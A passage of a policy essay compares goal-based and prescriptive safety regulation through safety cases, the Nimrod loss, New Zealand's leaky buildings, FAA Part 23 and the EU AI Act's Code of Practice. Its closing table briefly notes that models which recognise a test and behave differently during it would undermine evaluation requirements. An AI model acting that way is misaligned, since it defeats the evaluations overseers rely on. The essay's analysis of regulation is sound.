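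An inspector enforcing the duty to stop people falling still has most of the assessment to do after finding a written justification. UL 4600 divides this assessment between the developer's own experts, who judge the technical substance, and the independent assessor, who mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable.

### The wheel-braking study

Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013), in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, applied both approaches to the software of one aircraft wheel-braking system. They first developed an assurance case, which is a safety case broadened to cover other properties such as security, and then worked out how a developer would gain assurance in the same software by following DO-178C. They compared the results on clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort.

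DO-178C makes it easier to check whether a developer complied, but an explicit argument makes it easier to judge whether the work was adequate. Suppose the software could apply the brakes during take-off without a command. An auditor using DO-178C can go through the objectives and ask for the record that satisfies each, such as test results showing that engineers exercised the code as thoroughly as the guidance demands. The records won't show why this work makes unwanted braking unlikely enough, because the committee that wrote the guidance left out its reasoning. In an assurance case, the developer has to write that explanation for this particular braking system, and a reviewer can look for faulty steps. But the reviewer has to follow the whole argument before knowing whether anything is missing.

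A fixed list also makes an audit more predictable. The developer knows at the start which records the auditor will want and can estimate the cost from earlier projects. A developer with an assurance case may learn only at the review that the assessor finds a step in the argument unconvincing. But comparing the hours each kind of audit takes would be unfair if the shorter one did not assess whether the brakes were safe.

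The four researchers concluded that the approaches could complement each other, since a developer who follows DO-178C can add an argument explaining how the evidence supports safety. This conclusion is sensible, but it rests on a worked example of one system, and the same people prepared and judged both versions. Kelly and McDermid had also done much of the early research on safety cases, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recount in *Safety Cases*. A stronger test would give the two versions to separate groups of auditors, then record how long they took, which planted errors they found and how often they agreed. With only one system, the study also couldn't show which approach makes it easier to compare developers.

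### Can two reviewers reach the same verdict?

In their slides *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, Alan Wassyng of McMaster University and three co-authors objected that reviews of safety cases are hard to repeat because every case has its own structure and its own kinds of evidence. They contrasted software with older branches of engineering, whose standards are highly prescriptive, specific to one domain and focused on the product. Those standards define which properties an engineer must determine and sometimes the exact method of analysis. Two engineers who check the same concrete beam against the same code should therefore get nearly the same answer, whereas people who read a safety case must each decide whether it convinces them.

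Wassyng and the co-authors wanted to keep safety cases, which they credited with a "significant product focus" that most software standards lacked. But they wanted the safety cases for each domain to have a tighter structure and agreed methods of analysis. Two of them later worked on such a structure with Toyota's InfoTechnology Center. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, describes it. If every car maker filled in the same template, an assessor would know where to look for each claim and could compare two cases directly.

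Researchers at the University of York proposed a similar solution, argument patterns, which are reusable outlines with blanks for the details of a system. Developers use one common pattern to argue that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried a set of patterns in two real case studies. They assessed whether the patterns were flexible, exposed gaps in the assurance, and kept attention on the ways software contributes to hazards. These criteria concern what developers write, so a pattern could meet all of them without making two reviewers more likely to agree.

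Patterns have also had less influence than one might expect. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing them, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experience. A compulsory template would also bring back some of the problem that goals were meant to solve. If it assumed that a car first detects a pedestrian and then plans a path, somebody would have to revise it for a car in which a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands.

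When the Civil Aviation Authority drafted SW01, its rule for air traffic control software, it needed a way to hold suppliers to the same level of assurance even though they could draw on almost any international standard. The draft had five "assurance evidence levels", with higher levels requiring more rigorous argument and evidence. Bishop and colleagues thought the level should depend on the project as well as the danger. A team under pressure, with a complex requirement and a long chain of inexperienced subcontractors, should get more scrutiny than an experienced contractor repeating a small job. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but couldn't find a procedure fit to publish in a regulation. The supplier therefore had to propose the level and the regulator had to accept it, which left much of the comparison between suppliers to case-by-case judgement.

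### Starting from the conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection, that safety cases can lead to confirmation bias. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Engineers who write one know the conclusion in advance, so they may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among Leveson's main criticisms.

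Leveson defended prescription on the same ground in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. This is partly right. If a standard requires a test at both ends of a sensor's range, a team can't leave out the end where it expects trouble. The imaginary taxi company chose its own tests, and its engineers, confident in their detector, might never have thought to test it on workers in yellow clothing. But a required process controls only which activities take place. Someone still has to interpret the results, and an engineer who believes the brakes are safe can approve them in a compulsory design review as easily as he can accept a safety argument.

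Another engineer on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported seeing no systematic difference between assessments under the two regimes. The engineer said some companies presented the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and regulators that require safety cases. This is one person's experience, but it bears directly on the question. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept the risk of confirmation bias as a credible criticism. They reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the claim that developers always wait until the system is finished to write the safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

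If authors can't reliably correct their own bias, someone else has to look for reasons why the system might be dangerous. A summary of the mailing list dispute suggests that the two sides were closer than they sounded. Its author thought that all safety assurance needs strong review, understood Leveson to believe that strong prescription makes this review easier, and saw no contradiction between the two views. The scientific disagreement was about whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder.

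An assessor's independence is also a matter of degree. Someone from another department may be free of the design team's assumptions but still share its interest in launching on time. An outside firm avoids that pressure but may hope for more work from the same client. A regulator can instead pay or appoint the assessor, but then it must know enough to choose a good one.

### Do assessors need to know more?

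Critics also say that goal-based standards demand too much of regulators, because an assessor must "not only be an engineer but also a philosopher or logician". An assessor applying a prescriptive standard needs to understand only the methods it names, but under a goal-based standard the developer can use any method, so the assessor has to understand them all and be able to evaluate arguments as well.

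That summary comes from Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, who thought the claim seemed self-evident but pointed out that it needed evidence. Holloway worked for NASA and Johnson for the University of Glasgow. They proposed to study aviation safety in the United States and the European Union, because aviation had done well with mostly prescriptive standards and so had a lot to lose from changing them too early. A survey would first ask regulators about their education, training, daily work and knowledge of reasoning, and how often they used that knowledge. Small experiments would then test three hypotheses:

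- Regulators know enough to assess whether a system complies with current standards.
- Regulators don't know enough to judge which of several arguments for the same conclusion is strongest.
- Regulators don't know enough to assess an argument for safety that doesn't rely on compliance with current standards.

Holloway and Johnson thought the first was almost certainly true in aviation. The other two would be hard to test, because researchers would have to invent a system realistic enough to be a fair test but simple enough to have a right answer, and decide how much to train the participants. Holloway and Johnson expected few regulators, if any, to take part. Only the experiment on comparing arguments seemed possible with substitutes for regulators, and researchers would learn little from students about people who had certified aircraft for twenty years.

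They also accepted a reviewer's point that the whole organisation's competence matters more than any individual's. A regulator can assign a software engineer, a statistician and a specialist in human error to the same assessment, which makes the demand for a universal expert less worrying. But the regulator still has to recognise which specialists a case needs and find the money for them.

Several years later, the evidence on safety cases in general was still thin. The main study of their effectiveness that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found relied entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and Hawkins had both worked on the wheel-braking comparison, so they were not hostile to safety cases. The three explained that companies are unlikely to pay to develop a system twice under two regimes, and that researchers can obtain few real safety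 cases. They recommended watching how engineers actually use safety cases, then comparing rival explanations of how the work helps or harms. They thought it would be pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect at all, because a company could have spent the same money on another safety activity.

Developers may also lack the necessary skills. Bishop and colleagues gave three reasons why some British defence contractors struggled with goal-based standards. First, safety specialists were scarce, and those hired from outside might not know the industry's particular dangers or how the contractor's engineers had built the product. Second, many companies treated safety as something to add at the end, so the specialists had to justify a design they had not influenced. Third, evidence was sometimes missing. A contractor might have bought a ready-made component with no reliability record,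 or logged a product's faults but not its hours of operation, so it could not calculate a failure rate.

They suggested training, software for drawing and checking arguments, and reusing the justification for a component, such as an operating system, across several projects. They also wanted contractors to exchange examples of acceptable safety cases, but noted that it might be hard to find any that were not commercially confidential. A regulator could give the same published case to ten assessors and see whether they found the same weaknesses, which would test both Wassyng's objection and part of the competence claim. Until companies release more real cases, researchers will have to use invented ones or persuade a company to lend its own under a confidentiality agreement.

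### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed. The aircraft had a safety case, completed only eighteen months before the fire.

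*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the British government, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

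BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard from the hot pipes was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

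Weak checking was therefore a major cause. Anyone who had counted the open hazards would have seen that the analysis was unfinished, without having to find a subtle error of logic. Confirming that the required items exist is the most basic audit task, and it would have been enough to stop the sign-off.

Incentives and attitudes were also at fault. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they had little reason to search for a fault that would be expensive to fix. Haddon-Cave (2017) later added in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the ministry was undergoing a major reorganisation and funding cuts at the time and had outsourced the safety case.

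The decision to ask for a safety case is harder to blame. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's judgment that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But Haddon-Cave also thought that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" by lulling people into a false sense of security. Some were long, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and collected evidence for an answer their authors had decided in advance. This supports Leveson's objection, since a bad safety case can be worse than none if managers stop looking for danger once they have it.

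The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). These included a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, so the ministry kept the safety case but changed who checked it.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced a prescriptive building code with a performance-based one, partly to encourage innovation. Builders then put up many Mediterranean-style houses with a continuous outer cladding, untreated timber frames and no cavity behind the cladding to let water drain. Rain got in and the frames rotted. *Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) estimates that the damage affected at least 42,000 homes and cost at least 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives a range of estimates from 22,000 to 89,000 homes.

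The new code still let builders follow a prescriptive route. They could use an "acceptable solution", one of the old standards, and the law treated the result as compliant. If they proposed an "alternative solution" instead, the local council had to decide whether it had reasonable grounds to believe the design met the code. An opinion article in Building Today argued that the original acceptable solution for exterior cladding gave only nominal coverage to three types of wall and no effective coverage to windows. It also argued that no leaky building had complied with the code, since a wall that lets in water fails a requirement to keep it out.

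That defence of the code is true but incomplete, because a goal that describes the right result is of little use if the people who approve designs can't tell in advance which ones will achieve it. The Act moved decisions from national standards committees, which mostly made small changes to established practice, to councils, private certifiers, designers and builders. Mumford concludes that those who had to make the judgements lacked the expertise, and that officials either didn't notice this or didn't act on it. Apparently nobody did a formal risk assessment of the new cladding either. This case is the best real-world evidence that goal-based requirements need more competence, although it comes from one country and one industry.

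The danger also built up gradually. Builders adopted the cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons, and each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry. Even people who warned about one change did not foresee how badly the combination would fail. An official approving each material separately could have missed the problem under either kind of code. But a prescriptive code would have kept the old defences in place until a committee agreed to remove them.

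Incentives made matters worse. Builders, architects and councils shared the legal liability, but many of the building firms had closed by the time the damage appeared, so the councils paid most of the cost. The government then subsidised repairs for owners who gave up their claims against the state and the councils. Zuccollo and Hensen warn that people take more risks when they expect taxpayers to cover a large enough loss. Buyers also generally believed that the council's consent certified their house as weathertight.

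Writers disagree about how much the case counts against the performance-based approach. Ballantyne (2017), in *A Rail Tale*, reports Mumford's view that the country abandoned its old safeguards hastily, without enough thought about what would replace them. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* replies that the change had been in development for a long time. After adjusting the larger estimate, Layton put the net cost at about 1.4 billion dollars in 1991 values and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new code would have offset it. Nobody has shown that the gain occurred, so the calculation at most leaves the question open. In 2004 Parliament replaced the regime with one that Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as "still performance-based but more conservative".

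Monitoring indicators such as moisture after construction could have limited the damage. In *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation*, Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley argue that performance rules are easier to enforce when officials can observe the performance directly. But a wall can look dry for years while its frame rots. If officials had measured the moisture inside a sample of new walls each winter, they might have found the problem while far fewer houses were affected, much as the taxi company found its late detections before anyone was hurt. New Zealand had no robust system for monitoring new building methods in use. Measurements also help only if someone acts on them, and most of those involved were slow to accept the early evidence that the new designs were failing.

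### What a railway regulator had to change

Prescriptive rules can also be hard to audit. After five workers at New Zealand's national rail company died within seven months, a government inquiry in 2000 examined the company's approved safety system. It found that the system contained 1,000 to 2,000 documents and about 100,000 drawings, and described it as "probably impenetrable to outside observers". An inspector could check any one rule quickly, but nobody could easily tell whether the rules together made the railway safe.

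The Railways Act 2005 required each operator to have a safety case approved by the regulator, now the New Zealand Transport Agency. Ballantyne, who advised the agency on rail safety, admits that the agency was unprepared. For years it made little use of the safety cases and mechanically audited every operator's activities, much as a regulator would under a prescriptive regime. In 2013 outside consultants found its arrangements "less than an acceptable standard". They and other reviewers recommended more staff, a wider range of skills and a higher place for the rail regulator within the agency.

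The agency made such changes, then decided they were not enough. Its staff were used to controlling risks themselves by approving particular safety measures. They now had to leave the operator responsible for the measures and ask whether it had good reasons for choosing them. On a site visit, they might still look at a locomotive or a signalling procedure, but only to find out whether the company was competent and its safety argument believable. Ballantyne concedes that this is "a more subjective judgement" than an audit.

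The agency also stopped spreading its effort evenly and concentrated on the greatest risks. This made staff uncomfortable, because the next serious accident could come from a risk they had chosen to give lower priority.

Ballantyne's account partly answers the claim that assessors need to master every possible method. To assess a safety case, the agency's staff needed "broad, rather than deep" expertise, which included governance, assurance and the management of change as well as railways. The account doesn't show whether this breadth is harder to acquire than mastery of every method.

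Operators also had trouble. About 100 organisations hold licences, ranging from the national rail company to hobbyists who run restored trams and modified golf carts. Many small operators wanted the regulator to tell them exactly what to do. The regulator chose to simplify its requirements but refused to give these operators detailed templates, because it feared they would fill them in without thinking. Wassyng and others proposed templates of this kind to make reviews easier to repeat.

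Railway deaths and serious injuries fell significantly after the inquiry and the new Act. But the agency was still auditing the old way for much of that time, so the fall is poor evidence that safety cases made the railways safer.

Ballantyne's advice is also risky. The agency expects its staff to resist using their technical knowledge to double-check whether an operator has chosen the right safety measures. This keeps the responsibility with the operator, but an operator's argument can be fluent and omit the most important hazard. An assessor needs to know enough about brakes or fuel pipes to notice the omission, and needs the freedom to ask about it.

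## When is it worth writing goals, rules or both?

Goal-based requirements need assessors who can spot gaps in a safety argument. These assessors are expensive, and a regulator needs their skill for every new case. A committee also needs experts to write detailed rules, but inspectors with less training can then apply them many times. If the technology changes, the committee has to start again. Economists who study law have analysed this trade-off since the 1970s.

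### Paying now or paying later

A traffic law can set a limit of 55 miles an hour or require drivers to take reasonable care. Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, use these examples to show how the choice divides work between lawmakers and courts. Lawmakers must do research before they choose a speed limit, but a court then only has to establish how fast the car was going. A duty of care is easy to write, but the court has to examine the circumstances of each accident. Economists call the speed limit a "rule" and the duty of care a "standard". In safety engineering, the duty of care would be a goal, and a standard is a document such as UL 4600, which can contain both goals and rules.

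Precise rules also become outdated faster than general ones. Fon and Parisi trace this point to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). When brakes improve or cars get faster, someone has to reconsider a 55 mph speed limit, but a requirement to take "reasonable care" can stay in the statute.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a matter of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or official decides what a general duty requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply. Doing the research once, in advance, is cheaper when the same situation comes up thousands of times, but most of that research would be wasted on a situation that is rare and differs each time.

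Safety cases don't fit Kaplow's timing exactly, because an assessor usually decides whether a driverless taxi meets the goal before it carries passengers. But someone must still work out what the goal requires for each product, so his reasoning about costs still applies. Decker (2018) points out in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* that Kaplow also assumed lawmakers and later decision-makers would settle on the same requirement. That assumption is doubtful for a new technology, because an assessor with a finished design and its test results knows more than a committee did five years earlier.

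Fon and Parisi combined frequency and ageing in one model. In simplified form, lawmakers choose the level of detail *s* that maximises

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

N is how often people apply the law, V is the value of each application, ω is how fast the law goes out of date, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of each decision. More detail raises V and lowers C, but it also raises F, and it adds less value when the law goes out of date quickly. Lawmakers should keep adding detail until the cost of writing the next clause equals the value it will add plus the decision costs it will save over all its uses. More detail is therefore worthwhile when a law is used often, but less so when it goes out of date quickly. If N and ω increase together, as they might in a young, fast-growing industry, the model gives no general answer.

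Fon and Parisi found that the French, Italian and German civil codes of 1804, 1865 and 1900 varied in detail much as the model predicts. Those codes cover matters such as contracts and inheritance, so the finding is only weak evidence that the model applies to engineering.

### A simple cost comparison

Kaplow's reasoning can be extended to count rewrites directly. Suppose a regulator plans for T years. Detailed rules cost W to write and need r rewrites a year, each also costing W. Goals cost G to draft and need no rewriting. Assessors carry out n assessments over the T years, each costing c under the rules and a larger amount, d, under the goals.

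- Total cost of rules: (1 + rT) × W + n × c
- Total cost of goals: G + n × d

The totals are equal when

r = (G + n × (d − c) − W) ÷ (W × T)

Goals are cheaper if the rules need rewriting more often than the break-even rate. If that rate is negative, goals are cheaper even if the rules never need rewriting.

In an invented example, the period is ten years. The rules cost £2 million to write and the goals £500,000. An assessment costs £50,000 under the rules and £250,000 under the goals.

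| | Few assessments, fast change | Many assessments, slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments in ten years | 20 | 500 |
| Rewrites needed | One a year | One in ten years |
| Total cost of rules | £23 million | £29 million |
| Total cost of goals | £5.5 million | £125.5 million |
| Break-even rate | One rewrite every eight years | About 4.9 rewrites a year |

In the first case, the regulator pays £22 million for the original rules and ten rewrites, and the 20 assessments add only £1 million. Goals save most of that money. In the second case, rules save the regulator £200,000 on each of 500 assessments, and they would lose this advantage only if the regulator had to rewrite them almost five times a year.

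The number of assessments also depends on the pace of change. Suppose the 20 assessments in the first case are one for each of 20 developers. If every developer changes its methods each year and needs a full new assessment, there are 200 assessments instead. Goals then cost £50.5 million, while rules cost £32 million even with annual rewrites. This overstates the cost of goals, because a developer can often reuse much of its safety case, as the taxi company could when it replaced only its pedestrian detector. But goals are cheap in a fast-moving field only if assessors can review a change without repeating the whole assessment.

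### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison assumes that the regulator can rewrite its rules as soon as they need updating. Decker quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 1995 that the US Environmental Protection Agency took more than a year and a half to prepare a rule, half a year to collect comments and another sixteen months to analyse them and issue the rule. An agency that needs over three years for each rewrite can't produce one a year, whatever its budget. In the fast-changing example, the regulator would therefore be choosing between goals and a set of rules that is usually out of date.

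People can be hurt while they wait for a rule to be rewritten. *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (Wansley, 2015) traces the history of lead regulation in the United States. Manufacturers had been phasing out lead paint by the 1940s for reasons unrelated to health, but the first meaningful regulation came in 1971 and an effective ban in 1976. A legal ban on leaded petrol took effect only in 1995. In 1984 a senior federal health official estimated that about 80% fewer children would have been identified with lead toxicity if petrol had contained no lead since 1977. A more general law might have been just as slow, because the industry fought the restrictions and scientists took decades to learn how small a dose of lead is harmful. But the history shows that the harm done during a delay can far exceed the cost of drafting a rule.

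Wansley proposes keeping precise rules but planning the next one in advance. An agency would announce a stricter rule alongside the current one and commit to reconsidering once someone credibly showed that the stricter rule had become worth its cost. A company that invented a cheap way to reduce the risk could then trigger the change and gain an advantage over its competitors. This could work for a limit on lead, because the agency knows which way the limit will move. It would help less with software, because a committee writing rules for hand-written programs could hardly have drafted the next version for neural networks.

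The comparison also leaves out wrong verdicts. An assessor applying a goal may approve a dangerous product or reject a safe one, and wrong approvals can be expensive, as the damage from New Zealand's leaky buildings shows. A rule can also produce wrong verdicts, and the same mistake then recurs in every product it covers, as when a rule requires a one-metre rail and that height is too low.

Goals also impose costs on companies, because each has to find a method and prepare an argument for it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop of officials and researchers, some of whom thought this could be too expensive for small firms. Some firms would rather be told exactly what to do. Decker reports concerns that smaller firms under some goal-based regimes did either more than the goal required or less, and that a "compliance industry" of consultants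 often grew up alongside these regimes.

Companies may have to pay to comply again each time a rule changes. Shavell (2008) argues that past compliance reduces the net benefit of changing a rule, so rules should change less often than they otherwise would. Suppose 20 manufacturers each spend £1 million on new equipment after every rewrite in the first example. Ten rewrites would cost the manufacturers £200 million, ten times what the regulator spends on writing them. The regulator could exempt equipment already in use, but that would leave the old risk in place.

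### Stable goals above replaceable methods

A regulator can also write both, putting the goals in binding law and listing accepted methods, or means of compliance, in a separate document. A company that uses an accepted method gets a cheap assessment. One with a new method has to pay for a full assessment, but it doesn't have to wait for the law to change.

In the example with 500 assessments, suppose 95% of applicants use the listed methods and the list costs as much to write and revise as the rules did. Goals and the list together cost £34.5 million, only £5.5 million more than rules alone, and the other 25 applicants can use something new. In the example with 20 assessments and annual change, suppose half the applicants use the list. Goals and the list then cost £25.5 million, against £5.5 million for goals alone, because the regulator keeps rewriting a list that only ten applicants use.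 On these figures, the regulator in the second example would do better to start with goals and add a list when more companies need it or the methods change less often.

The European Union has used this arrangement for product safety since May 1985, when its member governments adopted a resolution known as the New Approach. The resolution confines the law to "essential requirements". Before then, the governments had tried to put technical details into the law itself, and often had to agree on them unanimously.

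1. European lawmakers adopt an essential requirement, for example that moving parts must not injure people who come into contact with them.
2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports the requirement. One such standard gives the distances that keep arms and legs out of reach of a dangerous part.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The standard is now "harmonised", and authorities must presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers.
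4. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show by other means that its machine meets the essential requirement. For some riskier products, an independent body has to check the design whichever route the manufacturer chooses.
5. If a government thinks a harmonised standard is inadequate, it can object. The Commission can then withdraw the reference, which removes the presumption without changing the law.

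The United States rebuilt its rules for small aircraft on similar lines. Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. The old version sorted aeroplanes mainly by weight and engine type, assuming that light aeroplanes were simple. When manufacturers began building light aeroplanes that were fast and complex, officials added stricter requirements, which also applied to simple designs. According to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), a committee of manufacturers and regulators reported a prevailing view in the industry that the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new aeroplane was to avoid novel designs.

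The new Part 23 took effect on 30 August 2017 and replaced most of the design rules with goals. Committees at ASTM, a private standards organisation, write detailed methods for meeting them, and the FAA decides which to accept. An applicant may instead propose its own method, or use the old Part 23 except where the FAA raised the level of safety. Under the old system, the FAA often had to issue special conditions or exemptions for a new technology each time an applicant proposed it. Now it can examine a method once and accept it immediately when another applicant uses it.

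The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, had to decide which details belonged in the goals. The draft defined an aeroplane's "empty weight" by listing traditional features. EASA objected that new technology would make it necessary to amend the definition, although the goals were supposed to last 20 years. The FAA agreed and left the details to the accepted methods. It can't yet know whether the goals will last that long, and by 2025 it had already amended Part 23 at least once more.

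For cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders, uniformity was worth more than freedom to choose a method, so the FAA kept precise rules. Accident investigators need comparable data from every aircraft, and rules on how airlines and others operate aircraft refer to the same specifications. One person warned that the rules would lock in old technology if aircraft later transmitted their recordings instead of storing them on board. The FAA agreed that this might happen but judged that changing the rules would affect too many other regulations.

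| Layer | EU New Approach | US Part 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in law | EU lawmakers change them through legislation, which takes years | The FAA changes them after public consultation; the rewrite took nine years from the first study in 2008 |
| Accepted methods | Standards bodies write them and the Commission publishes the references; this can also take years, but needs no new law | ASTM writes them and the FAA accepts them, about every one or two years |
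| A company's own method | The manufacturer chooses it and must justify it | The applicant proposes it and the FAA must accept it |

The accepted means of compliance with Part 23 have changed much faster than the requirements themselves. The FAA issued at least four lists between its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018) and the newest one, published on 18 November 2026. A new list can take effect on the day it is published, as the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) did.

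ASTM can't change the accepted methods on its own, because the FAA accepts only the versions it names. The FAA also made changes to 17 of the 63 methods in the first list, according to *FAA Accepts ASTM Standards for Part 23 Compliance*, a notice from AEA, a trade association for aircraft electronics.

When the FAA issued the new Part 23, it estimated costs of $3.9 million and benefits of $27.8 million. It expected $17.9 million of the benefits to come from safety improvements due to new requirements on stalling and icing, which it could have added to the old rules. It expected the other $9.9 million to come from savings such as simpler certification.

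### What regulators choose in practice

Decker, an Oxford economist, finished the review in September 2015 for the UK government, which published it in 2018. Decker found that regulators rarely use pure goals or pure rules. They add guidance and "safe harbours" (actions that automatically count as compliance) to goals, and qualifications and exceptions to rules. Decker also found little systematic research on how the approaches work, and drew most of the advice on choosing between them from theory.

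That advice mostly fits the cost comparison. Decker reports that people consider goals most suitable for fast-moving sectors and for risks too varied to list, while some regulators prefer rules where a hazard is obvious or bad practice has to change quickly. Decker also notes that some companies mistook a move to goals for a move to looser enforcement. A regulator that changes its approach may therefore have to show early that it will still punish violations.

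Coglianese's committee reached similar conclusions in "Summary Assessment", the last chapter of its 2018 National Academies report. It advised regulators to choose a design that suits the safety problem, and to consider their own ability to enforce it and companies' ability to comply. If either ability is missing and the regulator can't create it, the design may not work. Goals might be much cheaper for 20 developers, but the saving is irrelevant if the regulator can't hire anyone able to judge their safety cases.

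The committee thought safety management requirements could be useful where the danger comes from how the parts of a particular operation interact, since the regulator may not know enough to write rules for it. It also suggested that regulators and companies collect data on near misses. These data may not predict disasters well enough to support a legal limit, but they can help a regulator judge whether its approach is working. The committee complained that claims about the advantages of each type of regulation were too often based on anecdotes.

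### How layers fail

An optional method can become compulsory in practice. Abbott Aerospace, an aircraft design company, told the FAA that the ASTM standards would be "de facto law" because they offered the only realistic way to certify an aeroplane. Another company, Kestrel, objected that firms would have to buy standards from a private body instead of using free public guidance. The FAA replied that applicants could still propose their own methods or use the old Part 23, and that the standards were affordable.

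The FAA was right about the law, but it also expected that manufacturers "may be reluctant to bypass" internationally accepted methods unless they had something new. A company with its own method has to wait while officials examine it, and may also have to persuade foreign authorities. EASA heard the same complaint about its methods for air traffic software. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe noted that voluntary codes of practice sometimes work like the prescriptive rules they were meant to replace.

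Europe's harmonised standards have also moved closer to law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although its use remains voluntary. How many companies propose their own methods, and how long they wait for a decision, would be a better guide to how much choice they have than the standards' voluntary status.

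The methods can also be published after the goals. The FAA delayed the new Part 23 by eight months so that it could train staff and the industry could develop methods, but it published the first list more than eight months after the rule took effect. Makers of conventional aeroplanes could use the old rules in the meantime. The British defence ministry withdrew its software standard before a workable substitute was ready, and had no similar interim arrangement. The UN's guidance on driverless vehicles may also appear after the regulation it explains, and European standards on AI have been late.

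Old rules help less with new kinds of aircraft. When the ASTM standards had no method for showing that a seaplane would float properly, the FAA could let applicants use three sections of the old Part 23. But the 2025 list is meant for traditional aeroplanes, and the agency warned that unmanned aircraft and those that take off vertically might need other methods.

For these designs, officials have to interpret the goals with little guidance. A union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, asked how an engineer would recognise a "good compliance showing" and treat applicants equally. The FAA agreed that its guidance needed updating and said it was reviewing its policies. When the union and several companies complained that the goals were vague, the FAA answered that the old rules could indicate how much risk was acceptable, but those rules are less useful for an aircraft they never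 covered. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, feared a repeat of the problems with lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. It had found in that case that certification engineers needed better guidance and training.

The first company with such a design has to pay for the full assessment. Later applicants can benefit from its work only if the company doesn't keep its method secret.

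## Are today's frontier AI rules goals or methods?

Developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six American companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. Few clauses in these texts name a technique. Most require the developer to write down its own method, follow it and report on the results, so they are closest to what the National Academies called macro-means.

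### Europe's broad duties and longer code

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering.

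A Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", much as a manufacturer can propose its own method under the American rules for small aircraft. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

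That chapter contains ten commitments. Under them, the developer adopts a written framework for managing risk, identifies the systemic risks of each model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them where necessary. The developer also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Every developer must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

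| Requirement | What it fixes | Technical change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Act: evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | A method, in outline | Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it |
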